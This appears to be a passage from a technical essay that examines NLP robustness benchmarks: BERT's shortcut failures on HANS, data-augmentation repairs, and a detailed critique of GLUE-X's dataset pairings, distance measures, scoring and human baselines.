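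Choosing a seed by its validation score can do little to improve the test score, even when the test data are similar to the validation data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs on MRPC for each size of BERT. For BERT-base, the runs in the top 15 per cent on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Validation scores predicted test scores better for BERT-large, whose runs varied much more.

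McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences decide which one a training run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models fits this idea. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), researchers found that models that do relatively well on the overlap examples and models that fail on them lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Basins are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error. Further training on the same data would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind of model into the other.

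### Repairs with added examples

The shortcuts work because MNLI contains few examples that contradict them, so one fix is to add more. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples made from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, none of them in HANS itself. BERT then got 100 per cent on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1 to 84.4. DA, which cannot represent word order, still failed on many examples and lost more than six points on MNLI.

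BERT could have got a perfect score by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT got all the examples with swapped subject and object right without having seen any in training. It got 0 per cent of the entailed passives right, probably because all the passives in its added data were non-entailed. On a separate set of sentences with comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added data raised accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent on short non-entailed pairs, but only from 26 to 33 per cent on long ones.

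Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked how few added training examples would correct BERT's failure. They tested two explanations for it. Either BERT did not learn the relevant grammar in pretraining, or it learned the grammar but MNLI's examples do not show that inference depends on it. If the second is right, a few examples of one construction should correct the failure, and the improvement should extend to other constructions.

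They made the examples by swapping subject and object in MNLI's own sentences. For example, they turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. They tried adding 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs. The largest set is only about 0.3 per cent of the size of MNLI. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS examples.

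| HANS examples, not entailed | MNLI only | With exchanged subjects and objects |
|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 28 | 73 |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 83 |
| Passive premise | 1 | 13 |

The MNLI score stayed at 84. BERT got about half of the swapped examples right with 101 added pairs and all of them right with 405. The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the idea that BERT had learned this grammar but wasn't using it, since none of the added examples targeted those constructions. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with shuffled words and random labels, which did not help.

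After the repair, BERT was less accurate on overlap examples that are entailed, so part of the gain came from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy on passives barely improved, and directly adding passive examples helped even less, which suggests that BERT had not learned that construction well. Gains on the subsequence examples were also much smaller.

Both repairs require someone to know the shortcut beforehand. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) starts from the finding that models become more robust when their training data contains more counterexamples to a shortcut. Since writing counterexamples takes specific knowledge and many rules, the study tries multi-task training, in which the model learns several related datasets at once. Joint training should reduce the number of examples a model needs for each task, so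 the model may learn more from the few counterexamples already there. In GLUE's launch experiments, however, joint training raised the benchmark score, but the best jointly trained system got 0.22 on the diagnostic set and the best separately trained one got 0.28. Wang and colleagues suspected that the other tasks were interfering with MNLI. Those systems were BiLSTMs with far less pretraining than BERT.

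### HANS in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HANS as a standard measure of these shortcuts. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) tests whether a model's weaknesses get worse when it trains on examples generated by a similar model. The experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on MNLI. A second copy of the model generates new MNLI-style pairs, and HANS measures the weakness.

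*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and then counters them with product-of-experts training. The comparison again uses BERT-base, which scored 84.6 on MNLI, 52.4 on HANS and 9.5 on the non-entailed overlap examples after ordinary fine-tuning. With the shortcuts found by the new method, it scored 83.7, 63.8 and 54.3. A simpler method, which looks for single words associated with a label, gave 84.0, 60.5 and 40.1. The new method beat the simpler one by 14 points on the overlap examples, but its result varied by 19 points either way across three seeds, and the simpler method had only one seed. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is much clearer, though the MNLI score was about one point lower.

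HANS is also hard for some small models that have had no MNLI training. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a HANS score of 52.3 per cent for Gemma 3 1B IT, a model with a billion parameters that answers from instructions and a few examples. The researchers had identified parts of the model that help it link a phrase to a gap later in the sentence, as in "the book that she read". Making those parts 1.5 times as active raised the score to 54.9 per cent. A score close to 50 can come from guessing or from always giving the same answer, so it does not show that Gemma uses the three shortcuts. The result is also not evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

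### The objection that the sentences are unnatural

Bowman and Dahl object that adversarial test sets make current models look bad without measuring the abilities that matter, and their objection also applies to HANS. A model trained on ordinary English might fail on a sentence like "The lawyer by the actor ran" simply because it is strange.

The pattern of BERT's errors is the best evidence that they are not caused by the strangeness of the HANS examples. The entailed examples come from different templates but use the same core vocabulary and are just as stilted ("The tourists by the actor called the authors"), yet BERT gets at least 95 per cent of them right. Strange wording would not make a model fail on only one label. Some of the examples BERT fails on, such as the pairs with swapped subject and object, are also normal English.

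PAWS is also evidence against this objection, since its pairs come from real Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences, with human corrections, and BERT failed on them in the same way. MNLI itself contains a few such cases. In one validation example, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows one called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the names. The label is contradiction, and all 100 copies of BERT got it wrong.

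The sentences added in the repair experiments were often unnatural too. Min and colleagues' program turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". It also mislabeled some pairs, such as marking "The buyer met the seller" as not entailing "The seller met the buyer", when it probably does. BERT still learned something useful from the added sentences, and its accuracy on MNLI did not drop.

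The objection is stronger when it concerns how often such sentences come up. Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or about 0.07 per cent, contradict the lexical overlap shortcut. If ordinary text were like MNLI, the shortcut would almost never lead a model to a wrong answer. But MNLI's hypotheses come from workers who were writing quickly, and they are a poor guide to how often people swap a subject and an object in real questions or documents. HANS cannot provide that figure either, because the proportion of each kind of example in it was set by design. BERT's score of 16 per cent on the non-entailed overlap examples therefore shows how it reaches its answers, but not how often it would be wrong in use. Estimating that requires test data that other people collected for their own purposes.

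## How GLUE-X pairs GLUE tasks with outside test data

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and pairs each task with new test data, almost all of it from collections that other people made for their own purposes. For example, a model fine-tuned on snippets of film reviews has to label Amazon product reviews.

GLUE-X fine-tuned each pretrained model on one task at a time, trying several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch sizes (how many examples each step uses). It kept the version that scored best on GLUE's own validation set and ran it unchanged on the outside data. Fine-tuning used no text from the outside datasets, labelled or unlabelled. If Amazon reviews had been used to choose the settings, for example, they would no longer have tested the model on unfamiliar text.

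Yang and colleagues chose the settings using the same validation sets that provide the in-distribution scores. This slightly inflates those scores, because some settings do well on the validation sets partly by chance. The advantage does not carry over to the outside data, so the measured drop is slightly too large. The effect should be greatest on RTE, which has a small validation set.

Yang and colleagues left out WNLI because they considered its in-domain data insufficient for building an OOD test. Many models also give the same answer to every WNLI item, so they have no puzzle-solving ability that could decline on new puzzles. Without WNLI, GLUE-X averages cover eight tasks and are not comparable with the nine-task scores on the GLUE leaderboard.

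### The sixteen pairings

Yang and colleagues looked for popular datasets from other domains with the same type of labels as the GLUE task.

| GLUE task (training data) | Outside dataset | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | Film reviews | 50,000 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Reviews of local businesses | 598,000 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | Product reviews | 4,000,000 |
| SST-2 | Flipkart | Product reviews from an Indian online shop | 205,041 |
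| CoLA | Grammar Test | School English exam items | 304,277 |
| STS-B | SICK | Short descriptive sentences, rated for similarity | 9,840 |
| MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | Five genres absent from the training set | 9,832 |
| MNLI, matched | SNLI | Image captions | 570,152 |
| MNLI, matched | SICK | The same sentences, with inference labels | 9,840 |
| QNLI | NewsQA, converted | Questions about CNN news articles | 119,525 |
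| RTE | SciTail | Statements made from science questions | 26,527 |
| RTE | HANS | Template sentences written to expose shortcuts | 60,000 |
| MRPC | QQP | Questions from Quora | 404,276 |
| MRPC | Twitter | Pairs of tweets | 16,777 |
| QQP | MRPC | News sentences | 4,076 |
| QQP | Twitter | Pairs of tweets | 16,777 |

These are 16 pairings but only 14 different datasets, because SICK and Twitter each appear twice. Yang and colleagues report 15 datasets, which is the total if SICK is counted once for each of its two sets of labels. Zhang, Yang and Zhou give 14 on the project's code page, and the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists 16 evaluation datasets, the number of pairings.

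Most of the test sets are whole datasets, including their training data. For both QQP (404,276 pairs) and MRPC (4,076 pairs), the test set combines the original training and validation sets. HANS has 60,000 examples instead of 30,000, which matches the original set plus the 30,000 that McCoy and colleagues generated for their repair experiment. Sampling error is small at these sizes. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 points on MRPC and 0.02 on Amazon. However, a system like MT-DNN, which trains on all the GLUE tasks together, could not be tested fairly, since it would already have trained on some of the test pairs.

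### Two measures of distance between datasets

Yang and colleagues separately measured how much the words and the sentence meanings in each outside dataset differ from those in its GLUE task.

Word overlap compares the vocabularies of two datasets. GLUE-X reports it as an F1 rate without printing a formula, so it is probably twice the number of shared words divided by the sum of the two vocabulary sizes. Identical vocabularies score 1, and vocabularies with no words in common score 0. Calculated this way, the measure depends heavily on size. If a small test set uses 10,000 words, all of them among the 100,000 words of the training set, the overlap is only 20,000 / 110,000, or 0.18. This may be why MNLI has a lower overlap with its own mismatched half (0.097) than with SNLI (0.18), which has 58 times as many pairs as the mismatched half.

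The other measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Yang and colleagues drew the same number of sentences from both datasets and ran them through a pretrained model such as RoBERTa-base, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Each dataset thus becomes a cloud of points, and MMD measures how far apart the two clouds are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) has the formal definition for two distributions P and Q:

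MMD(P, Q) = the largest possible value of E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)]

Here X is a random point from P, Y is a random point from Q, E is the average, and f is any function of limited size from a family that depends on a kernel. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula for the similarity of two points. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the kernel alone is enough to estimate the square of the MMD from n points x and m points y:

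MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / [n(n − 1)] + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / [m(m − 1)] − 2 × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a point with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the first dataset, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.

A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2), which *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) uses as its example. The kernel equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. As an invented example, suppose each sentence is represented by a single number and the training set has sentences at 0 and 1. One outside dataset has sentences at 1 and 2, and another has them at 3 and 4.

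| Outside dataset | Similarity within training set | Similarity within outside dataset | Similarity between the two | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.039 | 1.13 |

For the nearer dataset, the between-set distances are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which give similarities of 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607. Their average is 0.587, so MMD² is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.587.

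Real estimates use many more sentences. Yang and colleagues sampled several times and averaged the results, because comparing every pair of sentences would have taken too much computing. They don't name their kernel. With a single Gaussian kernel, MMD² cannot exceed 2, but their values go up to 2.8 (between HANS and SciTail), so they must have used something else, perhaps a sum of several Gaussians. Their values can be compared with one another but not with MMD values from other studies.

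| Pairing | MMD | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI and its mismatched half | 0.037 | 0.097 |
| QNLI and NewsQA | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| CoLA and Grammar Test | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| RTE and SciTail | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| MNLI and SNLI | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| QQP and Twitter | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| MRPC and Twitter | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| SST-2 and Flipkart | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| STS-B and SICK | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| MRPC and QQP, in both directions | 1.3 | 0.14 and 0.16 |
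| MNLI and SICK | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| SST-2 and Yelp | 2.2 | 0.032 |
| SST-2 and Amazon | 2.3 | 0.011 |
| SST-2 and IMDB | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| RTE and HANS | 2.6 | 0.014 |

Yang and colleagues write that performance falls further as the distance between training and test data grows, and that CoLA is the hardest task because its test set differs most from its training data. Their measurements contradict the second claim. CoLA's outside test set, Grammar Test, is the third closest of the 16 pairings by MMD and the second closest by word overlap. Three of the four review datasets are among the most distant, although models do best on reviews. Both measures use only the text, not the labels. Two datasets with identical sentences and opposite labels would have an MMD of zero, but a model that labeled one perfectly would get everything wrong on the other.

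### How GLUE-X turns the results into scores

Yang and colleagues average the metrics within each task and then average the tasks, as GLUE does. They publish one out-of-distribution score per task, so the datasets within a task share its weight. If they share it equally, Grammar Test makes up one eighth of the GLUE-X score, as much as all four review datasets together, and HANS makes up one sixteenth. SICK, which is used for two tasks, makes up one sixth. Weighting the datasets by size would have been worse, because 62 per cent of all the test examples are Amazon reviews.

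The relative drop is the fall from the ID average to this average, as a percentage of the ID average. A model that falls from 80 to 60 has a relative drop of 25 per cent. The measure treats zero as the score of a model that has learned nothing, which suits correlations but not accuracies. On a two-label task with balanced classes, a model that falls from 90 per cent accuracy to 50 is doing no better than guessing, but its relative drop is only 44 per cent. On CoLA, where uninformed guessing scores 0, a fall to that level is a drop of 100 per cent.

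Yang and colleagues rank models in two ways. The robustness rank orders them by relative drop, so a mediocre model can place well by having little to lose. T5-small, for instance, is twelfth of 19 by GLUE-X score but fifth by robustness rank. The Friedman rank is a model's average position over the tasks:

Friedman rank = (rank on task 1 + … + rank on task n) / n

Across n = 8 tasks, a model that comes first on six and third on the other two has a Friedman rank of (6 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 1.5. Ranking uses only the order of the models on each task, so it avoids averaging accuracies with correlations. However, a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20, and adding or removing a weak model can change the ranks of the others.

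### Pairings that change the text and keep the question

In the review pairings, the task is still to decide whether the writer liked what they were reviewing. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, so they differ mainly in length. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) give average lengths of about 19 words for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, and about 230 for IMDB, 132 for Yelp and between 55 and 72 for Amazon. Longer reviews are not necessarily harder to classify, because they can mix praise with complaints but also give a model more chances to find an opinion.

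Yuan and colleagues object to choosing outside datasets by popularity. They compared datasets using SimCSE, which trains a model to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They averaged each dataset's vectors and measured how closely the averages point in the same direction, with 100 meaning exactly the same direction. The Treebank scored 84.6 with IMDB, 33.7 with Amazon and 19.4 with Yelp. By this measure IMDB is nearly an ID test for SST-2, but Yang and colleagues' MMD puts it further away than Amazon or Yelp. Differences in text length may explain the disagreement, if RoBERTa-base's vectors reflect length more than SimCSE's do.

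For their benchmark, BOSS, Yuan and colleagues use at most one dataset per text source, avoid datasets that are too similar to the training data, and prefer those that lower a trained model's score the most. The one-per-source rule would remove some of GLUE-X's repetition, although GLUE-X's four review datasets cannot dominate its average because they share a single task's weight. The preference for large drops is harder to defend as a test of whether scores carry over, because selecting datasets this way is bound to produce large drops. GLUE-X's popular datasets are a fairer sample in this respect.

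QNLI and NewsQA also share a task but use different text, since NewsQA's questions concern news articles instead of Wikipedia. However, QNLI's difficulty depends on how Wang and colleagues chose its pairs, so that the sentence most similar to the question often doesn't answer it. Yang and colleagues write only that they converted NewsQA to the same format. If they didn't select pairs the same way, the converted version would contain more easy pairs, and the score could understate the effect of switching to news articles.

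The mismatched half of MNLI is the mildest test, and it is already part of the GLUE score. The text in SNLI differs more, but SNLI shares with MNLI some of the cues that give away the label, so a model that relies on them can do fairly well on both. GLUE's creators also recommend SNLI as extra training data, and it is an outside test only for systems that were not trained on it.

SciTail uses the same two labels as RTE but covers school science, and none of its non-entailed pairs are contradictions. A lower score on SciTail than on RTE could come from unfamiliar vocabulary, the different mix of labels or weak inference, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

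### Pairings in which the labels follow other rules

MRPC and QQP both test whether two texts mean the same thing, but people labelled them by different standards, so a model that learned MRPC's standard perfectly would still get some QQP pairs wrong. The human-baseline study could not put QQP's standard into simple instructions. Another group of annotators labelled the Twitter data, which is in much more informal English.

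The smaller share of equivalent pairs in QQP (37 per cent, against 68 in MRPC) also lowers the score by itself, as it does between QQP's own training and test sets. A hypothetical classifier that finds 90 per cent of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the others would have a task score of 88.5 with MRPC's balance and 82.0 with QQP's, although its ability to recognise a paraphrase is the same in both cases.

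An earlier version of the benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also used RTE as an outside test for both paraphrase tasks, and both paraphrase datasets as outside tests for RTE. The rule about label types allowed this because all three datasets have two labels. But entailment, unlike paraphrase, can hold in only one direction. "A dog is running in the park" entails "An animal is outdoors" but is not a paraphrase of it, so a paraphrase model that correctly rejected such a pair would be marked wrong on RTE. The 2023 version drops these pairings.

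SICK raises a similar difficulty for STS-B. Its raters judged how related two sentences are, while STS-B's scale measures how close they are to equivalent. A sentence and its negation are closely related but not equivalent. Yang and colleagues also rounded SICK's decimal ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4 to match the benchmark's classification tasks, though STS-B has continuous scores. Rounding lowers the highest score a system is likely to reach. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a system that predicted every original rating exactly would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.96 with the rounded ones. This loss is small compared with the effect of the different rating question.

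### Pairings that change the task

Grammar Test differs most from its GLUE task. Yang and colleagues collected fill-in-the-blank questions from high-school English exams and inserted the answer options into the text. An example counts as acceptable if it uses the option that matches an English teacher's answer, and unacceptable otherwise.

One of the unacceptable examples in GLUE-X is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't". The question is grammatical, but the parts of the reply don't fit together. CoLA's examples, by contrast, are single sentences. Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that are strange only because of what we know about the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour". They also left out violations of rules that people learn in school, which are what an exam tests. If an exam question is about vocabulary, a wrong option can produce a grammatical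 sentence with the wrong meaning. One of the examples marked acceptable joins two full sentences with a comma, which many teachers would correct.

The share of acceptable examples probably differs too. If every question had four options and each option became an example, 25 per cent of Grammar Test would be acceptable, compared with 70.5 per cent of CoLA. A model that has learned to label most sentences acceptable would then accept too many.

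CoLA's own test data permits a cleaner comparison, because half of it comes from linguistics publications that supplied no training sentences. The best model in Warstadt and colleagues' original experiments had a Matthews correlation of 0.341 on sentences from familiar publications and 0.281 on the others. The majority vote of five linguistics students scored higher on the unfamiliar publications, 0.815 against 0.695, though they judged only 100 sentences from each half. A large fall on Grammar Test is therefore weak evidence that models cannot judge the grammar of new sentences, and much of the fall may come from differences in what counts as an error on the exam.

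HANS uses RTE's labels but is a challenge set, and Yang and colleagues average its scores with those from SciTail, which contains ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues chose the shortcuts and vocabulary in HANS to suit MNLI. RTE's training set is much smaller, so a model fine-tuned on it has had less chance to learn either the shortcuts or the constructions in HANS. If copies of a model vary on HANS as much as the hundred copies of BERT did, choosing a version by its in-distribution score leaves its HANS score largely to chance.

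The average does not show which of the two tests a model failed. A model with an average of 70 may have scored 70 on both datasets, or 90 on SciTail and 50 on HANS by answering "entailment" to every HANS example.

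## What the GLUE-X experiments found

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models for GLUE-X, and all of them scored much lower on the out-of-distribution data than on GLUE's own. The average score fell from 84.0 to 67.2, a relative drop of 20 per cent. ELECTRA-large scored highest on both, with 89.18 on GLUE's data and 74.62 on the out-of-distribution data, where human annotators scored 80.14.

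The 19 models come from nine families, including BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2, the successor to GPT. The other five are BART and T5, which were trained to rebuild damaged passages; ELECTRA, which was trained to spot words that a second network had swapped in; ALBERT, which saves memory by using the same weights in every layer; and DistilBERT, a small network trained to imitate BERT.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ID score | OOD score | Relative drop (%) |
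|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.7 | 72.8 | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| BART-large | 406 | 87.1 | 70.4 | 19.2 |
| T5-base | 223 | 85.9 | 70.1 | 18.5 |
| XLNet-large | 360 | 86.8 | 69.7 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 85.3 | 68.7 | 19.4 |
| ELECTRA-base | 109 | 85.9 | 67.8 | 21.1 |
| GPT2-large | 774 | 83.6 | 66.5 | 20.5 |
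| BART-base | 139 | 83.0 | 65.9 | 20.7 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0 |
| T5-small | 61 | 80.4 | 65.4 | 18.6 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 20.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 13 | 81.5 | 65.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT2-medium | 355 | 81.8 | 65.0 | 20.5 |
| XLNet-base | 117 | 82.3 | 64.6 | 21.5 |
| BERT-base | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9 |
| DistilBERT-base | 66 | 80.2 | 61.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT2 | 124 | 79.3 | 61.2 | 22.9 |

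### Which tasks account for the fall

The fall varies widely by task. The next table lists, in order, the average of all 19 models, ELECTRA-large, the best model on each task, and the human annotators. Falls are in points, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Task | 19 models, ID | 19 models, OOD | Fall | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Best model, OOD | Humans, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
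| SST-2 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 2.7 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 (ELECTRA-large) | 92.4 |
| MNLI | 85.9 | 73.7 | 12.3 | 89.3 | 76.9 | 77.6 (XLNet-large) | 84.1 |
| QNLI | 91.7 | 78.3 | 13.5 | 93.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 (T5-large) | 81.1 |
| RTE | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 | 88.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 (T5-large) | 86.5 |
| MRPC | 90.1 | 64.5 | 25.6 | 92.6 | 70.0 | 72.7 (T5-large) | 79.3 |
| QQP | 89.5 | 69.1 | 20.5 | 89.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 (ELECTRA-large) | 78.5 |
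| STS-B | 85.1 | 72.9 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 (ELECTRA-large) | 80.3 |
| CoLA | 59.6 | 19.3 | 40.3 | 74.3 | 37.9 | 37.9 (ELECTRA-large) | 59.0 |

CoLA, MRPC and QQP account for 64 per cent of the average fall. On these tasks, the labels in the out-of-distribution test sets follow different rules from the training labels. The average fall of 20 per cent therefore partly reflects these differences in labelling, as well as models' trouble with unfamiliar text.

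CoLA accounts for 4.6 points of ELECTRA-large's 14.6-point fall. Without it, ELECTRA-large's relative drop is 12.5 per cent instead of 16.3, and the average for all 19 models is about 15 per cent instead of 20. ELECTRA-large ranks first, but its lead over T5-large shrinks from 1.8 points over all eight tasks to 0.4 over the seven without CoLA.

Most of the drop on MNLI seems to come from SICK, one of its three out-of-distribution datasets. In *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retested ELECTRA-large on 3,000 examples from each out-of-distribution dataset but left SICK out of the MNLI test. The model scored 87.3, two points below its in-distribution score. Its GLUE-X score, which includes SICK, was 76.9, implying a score of about 56 on SICK.

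Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, measured SICK scores separately for two other models and found the same thing, with 53.2 for BERT-large and 57.4 for GPT2-XL, a larger GPT-2. SICK's sentences are short and plain, and ELECTRA-large does well at rating their similarity, so I suspect that SICK's annotators applied the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction differently from MNLI's. Neither study tested this.

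Qiu and colleagues also report separate scores for the two out-of-distribution datasets used for RTE. BERT-large scored 72.9 on RTE itself, 81.1 on SciTail, and 55.5 on HANS, a challenge set where always answering "entailment" gives 50. This model's drop on RTE therefore comes entirely from HANS.

The MRPC results may have a similar explanation. In the same study, BERT-large scored 80.1 on the Twitter pairs after fine-tuning on MRPC. If it did equally well on them in GLUE-X, where it averaged 62.1, it scored about 44 on the Quora questions. A program that labels every Quora pair a paraphrase gets an accuracy of 37 and an F1 of 54, which average 45.5. A model fine-tuned on MRPC, where two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, may therefore be labeling almost any two related questions as paraphrases.

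### Retests of two models

When the same group tested ELECTRA-large again, the result was similar to the one in GLUE-X. The eight task scores average 75.7 in the follow-up, compared with 74.6 in GLUE-X, and leaving out SICK accounts for the difference. Yang and colleagues report an average of 79.9, about four points higher, because they average over 15 datasets instead of eight tasks, so the four sets of reviews together count four times as much as Grammar Test.

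The follow-up's results are also a reason to be cautious about MRPC scores. It used two samples of the outside data, one for each language model in the study. ELECTRA-large scored 63.6 on the MRPC part of one sample and 37.6 on that of the other. A 26-point difference on thousands of examples is too large to be due to chance. The two samples probably contain different mixtures of pairs, and the score depends heavily on the mixture.

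The GLUE-X result for BERT-large is harder to reproduce. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and averaged three runs. Both studies use the same out-of-distribution data for six tasks.

| Task | Outside data | GLUE-X | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | NewsQA | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| SST-2 | Four sets of reviews | 91.5 | 88.6 |
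| RTE | SciTail and HANS | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| QQP | MRPC and Twitter | 69.3 | 74.9 |
| STS-B | SICK | 69.8 | 81.6 |
| CoLA | Grammar Test | 16.8 | 43.6 |

The two studies agree on QNLI but differ by 27 points on CoLA. Qiu and colleagues do not name the metric for each outside dataset. If their 43.6 is an accuracy, the two CoLA results may be compatible, because a model that accepts too many sentences would score low on both accuracy and Matthews correlation. If 43.6 is a Matthews correlation, GLUE-X greatly overstates BERT-large's drop on CoLA. In both cases, CoLA is the weakest evidence for the headline figure.

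Scores also varied between repeated runs. For BERT-large with ordinary LoRA, the standard deviation across the three seeds was between 0.2 and 2.1 points on the 13 out-of-distribution test sets. For GPT2-XL it reached 2.9 points, and with some variants of the training method it exceeded 7 points.

GLUE-X reports one selected run for each model and task. Repeating every run would have taken a lot of computing time, since BERT-large alone took about 680 hours on a single graphics processor and the whole study took more than 10,000. If each task score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two models' eight-task averages has a standard error of about 0.75 points. The five models from BERT-large to GPT2-medium in the first table lie within 0.8 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to noise. ELECTRA-large's lead of almost nine points over BERT-large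 is far too large to be noise of this kind.

### The comparison with people

For the human scores, a crowdsourcing company recruited annotators with an English degree or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. To give them the same problem as the models, Yang and colleagues had them read brief instructions and a few examples from the GLUE task, then label 1,000 examples from each outside dataset. Ten people labelled each SICK example, and two labelled each of the others. Average agreement was 0.857. The paper does not explain how the researchers settled disagreements between two annotators, where there is no majority.

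People beat every model on all eight tasks except SST-2, QNLI and STS-B. On SST-2, seven models beat the human score of 92.4, and ELECTRA-large's lead of 2.3 points is too large to be sampling error. The models' higher scores may not reflect better reading ability, since labels for online reviews usually come from the reviewer's star rating, which people can't always infer from the text. Only T5-large beats people on QNLI, by 0.6 points, and only ELECTRA-large does on STS-B, by 0.9. Both leads are smaller than the standard error of a human score on 1,000 examples, which is about 1.2 points, so they count as ties.

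Yang and colleagues put the human lead over ELECTRA-large at 6.69 points or more, but the averages in their main results differ by only 5.5. The larger figure comes from another set of human scores, which remains in an appendix:

| Task | Humans, main results | Humans, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| MRPC | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| QQP | 78.5 | 85.4 |

With the appendix scores, the human average is 81.3 instead of 80.1. According to a footnote, the researchers were still adjusting the scores for these three tasks. People lead on the same five tasks in both versions.

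On Grammar Test, the out-of-distribution test set for CoLA, people scored 59.0 and ELECTRA-large 37.9. Without CoLA, the overall human lead over ELECTRA-large shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3. Leaving out MRPC and QQP, the other two tasks whose labelling rules change, reduces it to 2.5. The remaining lead comes from MNLI and RTE, where people lead ELECTRA-large by seven and eight points. The claim that no tested model matched people on out-of-distribution data still holds, but the gap is smaller than the paper suggests.

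The comparison of how much people's and models' scores fall on out-of-distribution data is weaker. Yang and colleagues report a relative drop of 7.82 per cent for people, less than half of ELECTRA-large's, from an in-distribution score of 87.1. Calculated from the printed scores, the drop is 8.0 per cent. But 87.1 is how the crowdworkers hired by Nangia and Bowman scored on all nine GLUE tasks, and GLUE-X leaves out one of those tasks, WNLI. Without WNLI, the crowdworkers scored 85.9, which makes the drop 6.7 per cent.

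The two human scores are also hard to compare because they come from different people with different instructions. On QQP, the crowdworkers scored 70.0 on GLUE's own test data, while the GLUE-X annotators scored 78.5 on outside data. Scores should not rise on unfamiliar examples. The crowdworkers' score was too low to serve as a baseline because their instructions did not match QQP's labels. Without QQP, the human score drops by 8.9 per cent and ELECTRA-large's by 16.7 per cent. In all these versions of the calculation, the human drop is about half the best model's, but a proper measurement would have the same annotators label both kinds of data.

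The choice of human baseline also affects the contrast with GLUE itself. Five of the 19 models beat the crowdworkers' in-distribution average of 85.9, while none beats people out-of-distribution. Without QQP, the crowdworkers' in-distribution average rises to 88.2, and only ELECTRA-large beats it.

### Whether GLUE scores predict the outside scores

GLUE ranks the 19 models in nearly the same order as GLUE-X does. For the averages in the first table, the Pearson correlation between ID and OOD scores is 0.96, and each extra point on GLUE goes with about 1.2 extra points on the OOD data. T5-small moves furthest, from 17th to 12th place. GLUE was therefore a good guide for choosing among these models, although its scores greatly overestimated their performance on new text.

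Yang and colleagues also find a linear link between GLUE scores and out-of-distribution scores on most tasks, with MRPC as the exception. In the main text they describe the two scores as inversely correlated on MRPC, but in the appendix they call the link on MRPC and QQP extremely weak. The published scores match neither description. Across the 19 models, the correlation is 0.60 on MRPC and 0.71 on QQP, compared with 0.95 on STS-B.

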